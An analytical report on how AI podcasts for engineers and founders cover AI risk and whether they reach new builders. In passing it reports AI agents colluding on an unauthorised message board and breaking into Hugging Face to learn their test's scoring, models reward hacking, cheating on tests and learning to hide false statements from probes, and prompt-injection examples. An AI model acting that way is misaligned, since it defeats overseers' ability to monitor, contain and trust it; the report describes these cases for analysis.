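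He wanted to use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve video editing at Waymark. He expected some reward hacking, but he did not tell listeners to give up fine-tuning. He also hoped to interview the founder of OpenPipe, which does this kind of training for businesses and has claimed that reward hacking is fairly easy to control in a narrow setting.

Labenz next asked about continual learning, the idea that a model could keep learning on the job as a new employee does. He again started with the benefit to builders, who would find such models much easier to put to work. He then asked how a company would check a model that changes constantly, since any new experience might affect it as strangely as the insecure code did. He wondered whether the company would have to repeat its safety tests at every step. He also worried that the company with the best model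 would gain more users, learn more from them and leave its competitors too far behind to catch up.

Of the three methods, this is the closest to an engineer's daily work. A listener who doesn't care about AI taking over still learns that a fine-tuned customer-service model might insult or endanger customers. Such advice may not change what listeners build, but it gives engineers something to do, unlike Duvenaud's argument about civilisation.

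### A debate over California's AI bill

Labenz has also hosted a debate about a bill that would have directly affected some AI companies. On 4 May 2024 he released a two-hour "emergency" episode on California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of advanced AI models to carry out safety assessments and undergo outside audits, and made them liable for some harms. His guests were Nathan Calvin, Dean Ball and Steve Newman. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, and had helped shape the bill, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him that August.

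The Cognitive Revolution described the episode as a discussion of the bill's purpose, common misconceptions about it and ways to improve it. The guests considered whether government should regulate AI at all before discussing specific provisions, such as testing, transparency and whistleblower protection. They spent six minutes on the meaning of 10^26 flops, a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The longest chapter, at more than 15 minutes, was about the changes the industry wanted. Another was about the objection that safety is hard to legislate.

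For a founder, this had an advantage over an interview with Calvin alone, because Ball and Newman could question his account while he was there to reply. After legislators revised the bill, Labenz brought all three back for The Cognitive Revolution's *Final Analysis on CA’s AI Bill SB 1047*, so listeners could hear whether the changes had met the guests' earlier concerns.

### Different emphasis for different listeners

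In his June 2024 introduction to the Consistently Candid interview, Labenz described his own listeners as "already sold on the upsides of AI" and listed the reasons for hope he had given Sarah Hastings Woodhouse's audience. He said that technical safety work had gone far better than he expected over the previous two years, and that nearly all the leading decision makers in AI had engaged seriously with writing about its risks. He also said that some important governments had responded better than he expected and that the public was paying more attention.

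In the introduction, Nathan Labenz told regular listeners of The Cognitive Revolution that they could skip the first half, about his background and the benefits of AI, but that the second half would be new even to the most loyal. His audience had apparently heard less about his reasons for optimism than about his doubts. Some of those reasons were weaker than they sounded. Jan Leike had complained only a month earlier about the resources for OpenAI's Superalignment team, which suggests that a company's leaders can know the arguments about risk very well and still put other work first.

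Labenz uses another approach with people who don't follow AI. In the January 2026 episode, he said he tells them about his son's cancer treatment, during which he ran test results and doctors' plans through several AI models every day. A family friend had told him that AI gave her the creeps and she wanted nothing to do with it. After hearing his episode about the treatment, she felt much better about AI. He was pleased but said he wouldn't want her to lose her discomfort entirely.

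A listener then asked him about public figures who sound calmer in public than they are in private. Labenz said he didn't think there was much difference in his case. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe somewhere between high single-digit and low double-digit percent, and admitted that he had considered buying solar panels and a satellite internet connection for emergencies but had bought neither. He can change what he stresses without changing his estimate. Still, someone who hears only the story about his son will get a very different impression from someone who hears the estimate.

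### Correcting a mistake about a cancer trial

The hosts also have more chances to make mistakes because they cover medicine, business and AI research in one programme. In August 2026, the highlights episode for AI in the AM's relaunch covered a trial of a personalised melanoma vaccine by Merck and Moderna. The vaccine trains a patient's immune system to recognise features of their own tumour. The trial compared the vaccine plus Merck's drug Keytruda with Keytruda alone in patients whose melanoma had been surgically removed, and the combination was better at preventing the cancer from returning.

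The narration wrongly described the trial as having stopped early because withholding the vaccine had become unethical. The good results came from a planned interim analysis, and the trial was still running to find out whether patients lived longer. Labenz had also talked about the trial behind his son's immunotherapy, which he said did end early for ethical reasons, and the similarity may explain the mistake.

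The Cognitive Revolution's show notes include a correction under a warning sign and explain it using Merck's announcement. They also distinguish the melanoma trial from the one connected with Labenz's son. The correction is clear, but people who only listen will still hear the error. The notes describe the narration as "strictly orienting", with every verdict left to a host or guest, but in this case the narration included a factual claim about medical ethics.

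The same notes contain warnings about AI research. The narration introduced a study of ideas spreading between AI agents as "new Anthropic research", but according to the notes, it was a preprint with one Anthropic co-author. The notes also caution against treating figures that Narayanan took from Anthropic's August risk report as established facts. One was a threshold at which the company would expect AI to be replacing its staff. A founder who only listens to the episode could easily repeat that figure to colleagues without seeing the warning.

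## How do other podcasts for engineers and founders treat AI risk?

Five other podcasts interview many of the same people as The Cognitive Revolution or cover the same news, but they give AI risk very different amounts of time. Latent Space and No Priors are mostly about products and companies. Last Week in AI, a weekly news programme, has a policy and safety section. Machine Learning Street Talk is mainly about the nature of intelligence. The Dwarkesh Podcast, hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, had little on safety in early 2026 but covered almost nothing else by late November.

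| Podcast | Intended audience | Format | Usual route into safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Space | Engineers who build with AI | Interviews, mostly about an hour or longer, plus shorter "Lightning" episodes | Tests of models, interpretability and security |
| Last Week in AI | People who follow AI news | Two hosts discuss 13 to 25 stories | A section of the programme |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | General listeners curious about AI, science and history | Interviews of one to three hours, plus short essays | Arguments about superintelligence |
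| Machine Learning Street Talk | People interested in AI research and the philosophy of mind | Interviews, usually over an hour | Debates about intelligence, and some guests from policy |
| No Priors | People who follow AI companies and markets | Interviews, mostly of 30 to 45 minutes | An occasional guest on national security or from a laboratory |

Of the five podcasts, only Latent Space clearly describes itself as a show for builders. *By and for AI engineers* describes the show's audience as people turning AI research into working software. Patel promises only "deeply researched interviews", and his guests include historians of the Renaissance and the Spanish conquests.

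### How often safety is the main subject

Here are the episodes that Latent Space and the Dwarkesh Podcast released in the first three months of 2026, sorted by title and description:

| Main subject | Latent Space | Dwarkesh Podcast |
|---|---|---|
| Product or company | 14 (50%) | 2 (33%) |
| Technical research | 10 (36%) | 1 (17%) |
| Safety or policy | 1 (4%) | 1 (17%) |
| Other | 3 (11%) | 2 (33%) |
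| Total | 28 | 6 |

Latent Space's one safety episode was an interview with Joel Becker of METR about how long a task AI agents can complete on their own and what threats that ability might create. Counting an interview with the interpretability company Goodfire and a live discussion of models that cheat on tests as safety episodes too would raise safety's share to 11%, compared with a third of The Cognitive Revolution's nine episodes.

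The Dwarkesh Podcast's 17% comes from a single 24-minute essay about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The essay took up about 3% of the six episodes' eleven and a half hours. The tally doesn't include the 23 minutes of Patel's interview with Elon Musk that covered alignment and Musk's Grok model, or the 16 minutes of his interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that covered regulation.

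These counts measure attention, not quality. The essay counts as much as a conversation of nearly three hours with Musk, and a listener might learn more about risk from one hour with Becker than from a dozen vaguer conversations.

The choice of months also makes a big difference. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At least four of the 12 episodes the Dwarkesh Podcast released between 3 August and 2 November were about AI agents escaping control or AI speeding up its own development. All five episodes from 13 November to 2 December were about these dangers or how to respond to them. Latent Space released 32 episodes between 3 August and 2 November. Three had titles about safety, covering biosecurity, insurance for AI agents and how Anthropic releases its models safely. None of the 32 titles mentioned the break-in.

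### Safety as an engineering problem

Latent Space began as a newsletter in 2022 and added the podcast in 2023. Its founder, Shawn Wang, now hosts with Vibhu Sapra and other contributors. They tend to discuss safety through tests and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but most of their episodes on testing have little to do with danger. Five of the 28 episodes in the tally were about tests. Four of those covered which model is best, whether a well-known programming test still works, or how models cheat on it. Becker's was the only one whose title mentioned threats.

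The hosts have since covered security in more depth. In June 2026 they interviewed Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson about testing models after the release of Anthropic's Mythos. Both are from Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

Latent Space's February interview with Goodfire, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, shows how a safety subject becomes an engineering one. Myra Deng and Mark Bissell announced that Goodfire had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. They argued for interpretability by starting with a problem familiar to any company that customises a model. A developer can choose the training data but can't easily choose what the model learns from it, so the model may pick up noise, flattery or reward hacking along with the intended skill. Goodfire wants to find the part of the model responsible and change only that.

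Wang brought up the version of GPT-4o that was notorious for flattering its users. He suggested that OpenAI might have avoided the problem with Goodfire's help, and Deng agreed. Neither offered a test of this claim, and Goodfire was selling the kind of help he described.

The guests had stronger evidence for a narrower claim. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses Goodfire's method to detect personal information in customers' messages before the text goes to an outside provider. The method relies on probes, small classifiers trained to read a model's internal activity. Goodfire could not train the probes on real customers' data, so it used synthetic examples, but the probes had to work on real messages in English and Japanese. A probe adds almost no delay and costs much less than using a second language model to check every message.

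Bissell also gave a warning that could save an engineer weeks of work. Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for splitting a model's activity into concepts that people can name, but classifiers built on those concepts are sometimes worse at detecting false statements, harmful intent or personal data than probes trained directly on the raw activity.

On Latent Space, Sapra raised subliminal learning, in which one model's hidden preference carries over to another through seemingly unrelated training data. In Bissell's example, a model trained on strings of random-looking numbers developed a preference for owls. He thought this happened only between models that had started from the same initial settings, while Wang expected it to spread more widely. Bissell summed up the problem Goodfire wanted to solve as "Nobody knows what's going on". But the chapters specifically about safety and alignment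 take up less than five and a half minutes of the 68-minute episode and start after the first hour.

A month later, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, also of Goodfire, appeared on Labenz's show, The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026). They described using probes with reinforcement learning to reduce false statements, and the conversation also covered the risk of reward hacking. A model rewarded for satisfying a probe may learn to hide its false statements from the probe instead of making fewer of them, which would leave the developer with a worse model and a detector that no longer works.

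McGrath answered that training will find a way around any attempt to stop a model from learning what its objective rewards, so developers should change the objective. He also said, "Paranoia is a way of life in alignment research," according to the podcast transcript site StationLM. Like Latent Space, The Cognitive Revolution covers where probes are already useful, but it also covers how they might stop being trustworthy.

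### A regular place in the news

Last Week in AI covered probes under a different label, "Policy & Safety". That section of January's episode #232 included five and a half minutes on a paper about building probes for Google's Gemini. The hosts are Andrey Kurenkov, who works at a startup, and Jeremie Harris, whose main interests are AI safety and national security, according to the podcast's description of them. Harris was also a guest on Labenz's live show in February.

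All eight episodes from #232 to #239, recorded between late January and late March 2026, had this section. Taking every second one gives a count of individual stories:

| Episode | Policy and safety stories | All stories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| #232 | 3 | 20 | 15% |
| #234 | 2 | 22 | 9% |
| #236 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| #238 | 8 | 22 | 36% |
| Total | 17 | 77 | 22% |

The section also took up about a fifth of the running time, or roughly five minutes a story. It doesn't always include much about AI safety, though. In #233, the only item was about technology leaders condemning violence in Minnesota. In other episodes, the section covered Anthropic's study of which jobs AI might replace and a suicide lawsuit against Google. It started after the first hour in six of the eight episodes, so many listeners may have stopped by then.

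The format is most useful in episode #238 of Last Week in AI. Seven of the episode's eight policy and safety stories were about research or testing, and the show's notes link to the original work. One paper was about detecting messages that a model hides in ordinary text, and another was about whether a model's written reasoning matches what it has already concluded. The hosts also spent about four and a half minutes on ways to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning, the problem Labenz had described to developers two months earlier. A listener who fine-tunes models would learn that defences existed and where to read about them, but would have to read the paper to judge whether they worked.

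The hosts of Last Week in AI sometimes draw larger conclusions. In *#241*, from spring 2026, one argued that the newest models had become so dangerous to security that developers couldn't justify releasing them immediately. The host gave the example of an attack that emptied a bank's accounts and deleted its records, after which, the host said, "We're back to a paperwork society."

The same episode covered experiments in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. One host thought the results strongly suggested that AI could already automate some alignment research, as long as a computer could score the answers. That condition excludes a lot of alignment research, such as detecting deception, because a deceptive model may give the same answers as an honest one and scoring them would not reveal the difference.

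### Patel's arguments about superintelligence

Patel takes the opposite side on whether to release powerful models early in his latest essay, published on 2 December 2026. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI should release the secret models they use internally. He expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. He thinks laboratories should be like utilities, and should not use exclusive access to superintelligence to expand into every kind of business. One chapter is titled "The real world is the only alignment eval we have", and in another he says that the public can't react to models it never sees.

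Labenz expressed a similar worry in August and proposed limiting how far a laboratory's next internal model could get ahead of its best released one. His proposal would slow the laboratory down, whereas Patel wants lawmakers to encourage release. The bank example is a good argument against releasing models quickly, because people who want to attack a bank would get the model at the same time as everyone else.

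In a November essay, Patel told listeners that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, but that three months of arguments had changed his views a great deal. He then spent 65 minutes answering named critics of the essay. Among other things, they asked whether AI research can be checked automatically, as a proof can, and whether many competing models would restrain one another.

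He argues at length with researchers and laboratory leaders, but mostly about different topics with each group. In their February interview, he and Amodei spent twice as long on how AI companies will make a profit as on regulation. The longest discussions of catastrophe came later in the year, mainly with people who work on AI risk or forecasting.

One of them was Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, where he invented reinforcement learning from human feedback. He had just joined OpenAI's board when he spoke to Patel, but he said he was speaking as a private citizen. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's description of the November episode, he sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down.

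Christiano wants laboratories to pause further progress on algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He thinks they can't do this yet. If AI began rapidly improving itself, he argues, China could steal the result partway through. If a laboratory then saw its own model going wrong, stopping would be too risky because somebody else would have a copy.

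He is not confident about alignment either. He expects that fixing reward hacks and building better ways to grade models' work will help for the next few generations. After that, he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will work out how to control it while they are improving themselves.

Eleven days later, Patel released a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil thought it was too early to pause, but both thought even a 20% chance required a serious plan. They also agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence might require a treaty. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed.

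They disagreed about whether the good behaviour of today's models is good evidence of how future ones will behave, when those models would vastly outnumber people and think better than they do. Developers also have to decide whether a model that behaves well in tests will keep doing so with more power. Erdil also made forecasts that listeners can check. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

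### Sceptics, officials and the rare safety guest

Machine Learning Street Talk, run by Tim Scarfe with regular appearances by Keith Duggar, promises discussion of AI with "the hype surgically removed". Scarfe gives time to people who doubt the usual claims about AI, such as the Berkeley professor Michael I. Jordan, his guest in a May 2026 episode called "Intelligence is collective, not artificial". But not all of his guests are sceptics. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach argued in November that consciousness might need an algorithm not much more complicated than the transformer. Patel has also given sceptics plenty of time, including Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, who thinks language models are a dead end.

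Doubting that current AI is intelligent also doesn't mean thinking it is safe. Ten days after the Jordan episode, Machine Learning Street Talk released "When AI Decides You're a Threat", an 80-minute interview with Brad Carson, a former US congressman and Pentagon official. The episode's notes cite Phalanx, a naval gun that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, and, less than a minute later, Neel Nanda's work on interpretability. The order suggests that the conversation moved from automatic weapons to whether anyone can find out why a machine chose its target. Later references include an AI governance researcher, an early theorist of bombing from the air and a member of Congress. A weapon can kill people if it selects the wrong target, so this kind of danger doesn't depend on superintelligence.

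The investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil host No Priors. Its list of 100 episodes from June 2024 to July 2026 is mostly interviews with company leaders. The only guest from an organisation devoted to AI safety was Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who appeared for 36 minutes in March 2025 to discuss national security strategy and tests of AI. The hosts chose that conversation as one of their favourites in *The Best of 2025 (So Far) with Sarah Guo and Elad Gil* (2025).

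They also interview people in government, so "companies and markets" describes the show a little too narrowly. Four of the 100 episodes featured US officials then in office, including Emil Michael, the under secretary of war, who discussed AI in warfare. The show sometimes covers safety as a business too, as in a May 2026 interview with the chief executive of Onyx Security, which sells companies an "AI guardian".

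In June 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown talked to No Priors for 36 minutes about why traditional tests fail to measure modern models. In September he spent 80 minutes with Patel on large groups of AI agents, whether AI will improve itself, and how anyone would know beforehand that the models were aligned. The Hugging Face break-in happened between the two interviews and accounts for some of the difference. Still, a founder who heard only the first would know more about which model to use but would have little reason to consider that an AI might set its own goals.

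### Keeping an agent within its limits

Engineers who build agents and researchers who worry about catastrophe both want to know how to stop an agent from doing something it shouldn't. Aman Singh, lead AI engineer at the wealth management company Arca, gave an engineer's answer on Latent Space's *Agents Prompt People* in late October 2026. Arca's agents work on tasks that can last up to ten days. They track each client's affairs, analyse them and propose what to do next, but a human adviser makes every trade and moves all the money.

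Singh said that Arca's safety restrictions are "fully deterministic", meaning that ordinary code with fixed rules enforces them. The agent can use certain tools by itself, but none that puts a client at risk, and it can't persuade the code to make an exception, as it might persuade another AI model. Arca also checks for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in the text it reads. When the agent writes code to work with client data, another system translates that code into a strict format and discards the original.

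A listener who builds agents could copy this design, which protects clients even if the model makes mistakes and doesn't require the developer to know the model's goals. Latent Space's article on the interview has less on what happens when the limits fail. For example, an adviser who has approved a hundred good proposals may stop reading them carefully. Fixed rules also protect only against actions that somebody thought to forbid, and only on systems where the rules apply.

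Patel's September interview with Ajeya Cotra was about a case where the limits did fail. Cotra and two colleagues had investigated the Hugging Face break-in for METR and Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test they were taking.

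According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel and Cotra then discussed what this means for training smarter AI that might help build its own successors. Their listeners learn that isolation needs to be tested, and that agents can work together to defeat it in pursuit of a goal as ordinary as a better score. They learn less about what to do at work. Arca buys its models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so an engineer there has no say in how those companies train them.

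The possible losses are also very different. If one of Arca's agents proposes a bad trade and the adviser approves it, a client loses money and the firm can change its rules the next day. Christiano worries about a system that people could no longer correct. An engineer who has heard only Singh could reasonably conclude that good permissions solve the problem. That may be true for a wealth manager, but it is much less certain for a laboratory whose agents can find weaknesses in the computers that run them.

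## Who listens, and do safety podcasts already reach them?

An engineer who listens only to Latent Space would hear much more about AI risk by adding The Cognitive Revolution, but nobody has published how many such engineers the show reaches. Its advertising figures describe a large, mostly male and well-paid audience. They don't show how many listeners build AI or how many already follow a safety podcast.

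### Downloads, subscribers and views

The show averages more than 500,000 downloads a month and has more than 34,000 YouTube subscribers, according to its BuySellAds listing for sponsors. According to the same listing, 55% of viewers are in the United States, 88% of the audience is male, 58% is between 28 and 44, and 42% has a household income above $200,000 a year.

The listing is undated and doesn't explain how these figures were collected. It describes the show as weekly, although the show has averaged about two episodes a week since it began. It also refers to "viewers" in one place and "readers" in others, so the age and income figures could describe podcast listeners, YouTube viewers or newsletter subscribers.

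Newer figures come mainly from YouTube. Choppity, a video-editing software company, lists 45,000 subscribers. Its page has no date either, but the count is probably later because it is higher. Choppity's figures of 180,000 followers on Spotify and 220,000 on Apple Podcasts are estimates. Pod Engine had recorded 20,469,511 YouTube views as of 1 December 2026, or about 50,000 for each of the show's 405 episodes.

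The show also reportedly pays to promote its videos, so some of those views probably came from people who saw an episode as an advertisement and may not have watched for long. But advertisements can reach people who would never have searched for the show, while YouTube's ordinary recommendations depend heavily on what someone already watches.

### From downloads to people

Rephonic, another podcast directory, counted 302 episodes in mid-December 2025, and Pod Engine's later count implies about nine new episodes a month since then. At eight or nine episodes a month, 500,000 monthly downloads would be about 55,000 to 63,000 per episode. If the listing dates from when the show was weekly, the same total would be about 125,000 per episode.

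Those averages count every download as if it were for a new episode, but the monthly total also includes downloads of old episodes, such as the 2023 one on Mamba. If a fifth of downloads were for old episodes, nine new episodes would average about 44,000 each.

The number of people is even less certain. If every listener downloaded all nine new episodes and nothing else, 500,000 downloads would mean about 55,000 people, compared with 500,000 people if everyone downloaded only one. Repeat downloads, such as one person downloading an episode on both a phone and a laptop, lower both estimates. Many apps also download new episodes automatically, including ones the subscriber never plays.

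Other public numbers don't help much in estimating the show's audience. Pod Engine found 246 ratings on Apple Podcasts and Spotify in November 2026, but most listeners to any podcast never rate it. Rephonic listed the show 91st in Apple's US technology chart and 56th in Australia's in December 2025, but chart positions don't measure audience size.

### What would count as new reach

The show reaches somebody new with safety material only if the listener builds AI, doesn't already follow safety media, and hears the safety material. An investor who learns about AI risk from Labenz may be important but isn't a builder. An engineer who has subscribed to 80,000 Hours for years has probably heard similar arguments there. A founder may stop listening before the safety discussion starts.

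Nobody has published the shares needed to estimate how many new people an episode's safety discussion reaches, so the ones here are invented. Suppose 60,000 people play an episode, half of them build AI, half of those builders don't follow safety media, and a third of that group stay for the safety discussion. The discussion then reaches 5,000 new people. If each share were 80%, it would reach about 31,000.

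The show's description of its audience gives only a rough idea of how many listeners are builders. The Cognitive Revolution's *Sponsor Our Show* lists founders, investors, "avid technologists", executives, wealthy people and people who run media businesses. It doesn't mention engineers or product managers, though some of the technologists presumably are. The high incomes listed on BuySellAds would fit senior engineers, lawyers and investors equally well.

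There is better evidence that many builders are fairly new to AI. Yaron surveyed 500 people working on AI engineering for *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (2025). Of those with at least ten years' experience in software, 45% had worked with AI for three years or less. The figure was 51% in Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), which surveyed more than 1,000 people. So about half of these experienced people started working with AI after ChatGPT's release.

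They also have a practical reason to be interested. Among teams using agents, 89% let the agents write data, up from 52% in 2025, and Amplify Partners found no consensus on how to monitor agents. A show explaining how agents misbehave would probably be useful to many of these people and new to some. But a developer who took up AI in 2023 could have started following safety podcasts that same month.

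### Recommendations from engineers and executives

Gene Kim, who writes about managing software teams and runs conferences for technologists at large companies, is the best individual example of new reach. In February 2025 he introduced Labenz at one of his events and said he had listened to nearly every episode. Two episodes with Apollo Research, which tests AI models, had covered AI systems that deceive and scheme against people. Kim found them shocking and asked Labenz to teach his community about the subject.

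In his talk *Research Revealing Deception And Scheming In LLMs* (2025), Labenz spent the first 13 minutes on what AI could do and then turned to its bad behaviour. Some of his examples were ordinary problems for a company with a chatbot. In one, a customer gets the chatbot to write attacks on the database of the application it runs in. In another, a prompt injection made a model squawk like a chicken when somebody asked it to summarise a paper.

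Kim thought some of the scenarios looked alarmingly close to what large companies were already doing with AI, and he doubted that most of their quality and security teams planned to test for them. He works with builders and heard the safety episodes, but he didn't say whether he also followed safety podcasts. His community may be better evidence that the episodes can reach new people, because he expected the material to surprise them. He knew them well, but this is still one person's judgement of what other people had heard.

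Shawn Wang of Latent Space recommended the show in October 2023 for its hour-long review of research on safety and the inner workings of models. He already knew about an Anthropic paper it covered, but hadn't heard of some of the others. Wang followed AI for a living and still learned about safety research from Labenz. Most engineers follow AI less closely and might have learned more, if they listened.

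The other endorsements on The Cognitive Revolution's sponsorship page are less specific. Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*, grouped the show with Latent Space and No Priors and said he preferred technical experts to journalists as hosts. Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, enjoyed an episode over two days of commuting. Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, praised an interview with his own colleagues. The show chose these remarks to attract sponsors, and they date from 2023 and early 2024. They show that influential people listened, but only Wang mentioned safety.

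### Signs of a shared audience

People interested in AI safety know The Cognitive Revolution. Someone informally polled roughly 50 people on which AI safety creators they watched or liked best. Everyone first named Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos explaining AI safety, and The Cognitive Revolution was one of the two next most popular answers. Most of the answers came from a San Francisco co-working space and a regular social event, and the pollster acknowledged that the sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety.

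The poll is good evidence that people in that community listen, but they could be a small part of the audience. If 5,000 people who follow AI safety closely listened to every episode, they would make up less than a tenth of an audience of 55,000.

Some podcast apps suggest 80,000 Hours and the Future of Life Institute's podcast, which also covers AI risk, to people who look up The Cognitive Revolution. But none of the shows on Rephonic's December 2025 list of what people "also subscribe to" presents itself as a safety podcast. The list consists of No Priors, Machine Learning Street Talk, the Dwarkesh Podcast, This Day in AI and Practical AI.

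Neither kind of recommendation shows how many listeners two podcasts share. An app may suggest two podcasts together because they cover similar subjects. A short list of other subscriptions will favour big podcasts, so a small safety podcast could share nearly all its listeners with Labenz's podcast and still not appear.

Rephonic's list is also a year old, and the Dwarkesh Podcast has changed a lot since then. Someone who subscribed for interviews about chips and history has now heard Christiano, Kokotajlo and Cotra discuss losing control of AI. That listener has heard hours of the arguments made on safety podcasts without following one. The Cognitive Revolution probably reached builders who were new to the subject more easily in 2023 than it does now.

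When The Cognitive Revolution republishes episodes from safety podcasts, it brings safety material to people who don't subscribe to those podcasts. In December 2025 Labenz republished a two-hour debate from Doom Debates, a podcast about whether AI will destroy humanity. The physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball argued over whether to ban superintelligence, and builders who had never heard of Doom Debates found the episode in their usual feed. The following month, the feed included an interview from the Future of Life Institute's podcast.

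When a safety podcast plays Labenz's work, as 80,000 Hours did with his story about OpenAI, it reaches listeners who already follow the subject. Any who then subscribe to The Cognitive Revolution increase the overlap between the two audiences. Labenz also exchanges episodes with shows that have little to do with safety. In February 2026 the legal and national security publication Lawfare ran *Scaling Laws* (2026), his conversation with its hosts Frazier and Rozenshtein, and called his show "our second favorite AI podcast". Many of Lawfare's listeners were probably new to his work, but a podcast on AI and the law seems more likely to reach lawyers than builders.

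The show's reputation may also put off the people it would need to reach. A guide to AI podcasts from divbyzero, last checked in August 2026, recommended Latent Space for "AI engineers and builders" and The Cognitive Revolution for "capabilities, agents, and safety". For The Cognitive Revolution, it suggested starting with an episode featuring Apollo Research. An engineer who wanted to avoid discussions of safety could easily choose Latent Space on that advice.

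### The MATS notices

The most direct attempt to turn listeners into safety researchers began on 3 December 2025, when The Cognitive Revolution added a "PSA for AI builders" to its episode descriptions. The notice invited builders to register for news of the summer 2026 fellowship at MATS, a 12-week programme that pairs people who want to do AI safety research with experienced mentors. It ran on six consecutive episodes through 19 December, including ones on a Chinese model company, Polish language models, and AI's use of energy and water.

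The notice opens with a question about whether the reader is interested in "alignment, governance, or AI safety". People who already follow those subjects are much more likely to click than people who have just discovered them.

MATS used a special web address for the show, so it could in principle count the visitors who came from there, but it has not published the result. The count also wouldn't distinguish regular 80,000 Hours listeners from complete newcomers, because both would follow the same link.

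About 2,200 people applied for that summer's programme, and MATS offered places to about 120 of them, according to its analysis of alumni outcomes. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 of the applicants, or 26%, had applied before. The other 1,600 or so were applying for the first time, but many could have been reading about AI safety for years.

A rise in applications wouldn't settle the matter either, because they were already growing fast. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, told Labenz in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that applications were growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 a year and that MATS had only just started to advertise. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports a steeper increase, of about 20 times in three years. If one in a thousand of 60,000 listeners had applied, MATS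 could easily miss those 60 people among 2,200 applicants unless it asked how they had heard of it.

MATS had tried something similar in 2023, when Robert Miles mentioned the programme on his YouTube and TikTok channels. It expected the average quality of applicants to drop somewhat as a result. While applications were still open, MATS wrote in *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* that it had "yet to see a massive influx" from those channels. Miles has a large audience interested in AI safety, so a mention on a show for builders would probably bring in fewer applicants unless its listeners were unusually well qualified.

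Kidd said the median MATS fellow was 27, just below the age group that makes up most of Labenz's audience, according to the BuySellAds listing. He also said that safety organisations badly wanted experienced people who could manage others, and founders who could start new organisations. A 40-year-old engineering manager who heard the notice would be an unusual applicant, but might be the kind of person those organisations struggle to find.

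### Surveys of how people enter AI safety

Another way to look for new reach is to ask people working in AI safety, or trying to, what brought them there. Such surveys show that online media can bring in people the field didn't know about. Commenting on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, an organiser of one survey estimated that half the respondents came from Miles's audience. Most were people the organisers had never dealt with. The organiser based this estimate on when the answers arrived, not on what respondents said. Filling in a survey takes much less commitment than applying for a research fellowship, which may be why MATS saw no similar surge.

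A more recent effort targeted people outside the field. On 22 May 2026 a former Google employee posted a "Plea to the Laid-off" on LinkedIn, urging technology workers who had lost their jobs to consider AI safety. According to *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post*, the post appeared on screens 118,000 times in 12 days, partly as a paid advertisement, and led to 2,200 views of the full article. The author received 27 calls within a day. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses and helped pay for the advertising, said in the comments that it had so far counted five course applications crediting the post.

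BlueDot traced only five applications to a LinkedIn post that appeared 118,000 times, so a large audience figure can correspond to very few applications. This is still a better measurement than anything published for The Cognitive Revolution, because it connects particular applicants with a particular post. A podcast may do better than a LinkedIn post, since its listeners spend hours with the host, but nobody has compared the two.

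Even an accurate count of applications would miss most of the people who matter here. Safety material has reached a developer who hears Labenz on fine-tuning and decides to filter a chatbot's outputs, even if that developer stays in the same job. A survey of the show's own listeners could include such developers, but surveys of people entering AI safety will not.

Such a survey can be simple. In June 2023 the safety podcast AXRP asked its audience about their careers in a form with three required questions, all multiple choice. In 2025 Yaron asked AI engineers to pick every podcast they actively learned from at least once a month. Latent Space came first, but it had helped run the survey, and Yaron acknowledged the bias.

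A ranking counts each podcast separately, so it can't show how many people chose both a builder podcast and a safety podcast. The individual answers could, if respondents had both kinds to choose from, but they would cover only what people listen to now. An engineer who found 80,000 Hours through Labenz would count in the overlap, even though The Cognitive Revolution reached that engineer first. A survey would therefore have to ask which safety podcasts, newsletters and websites people followed before they heard his show.

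## Does hearing about risk this way change what builders think or do?

An article or talk about AI risk can change people's views within an hour, especially if they hadn't heard much about it before. But none of the experiments described below used a podcast, and the only one that recruited AI professionals found no significant change in their beliefs. There is even less evidence that builders then work differently, and most of it is individual stories.

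### Trust, relevance and unplanned listening

Labenz has built things with the tools he discusses, so an engineer who tries his advice on fine-tuning and finds it sound has a reason to take him seriously when he describes models that deceive people. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022 and found that machine-learning researchers preferred safety material written by their peers, with more technical detail and less philosophy. However, preferring that material doesn't mean they were persuaded by it.

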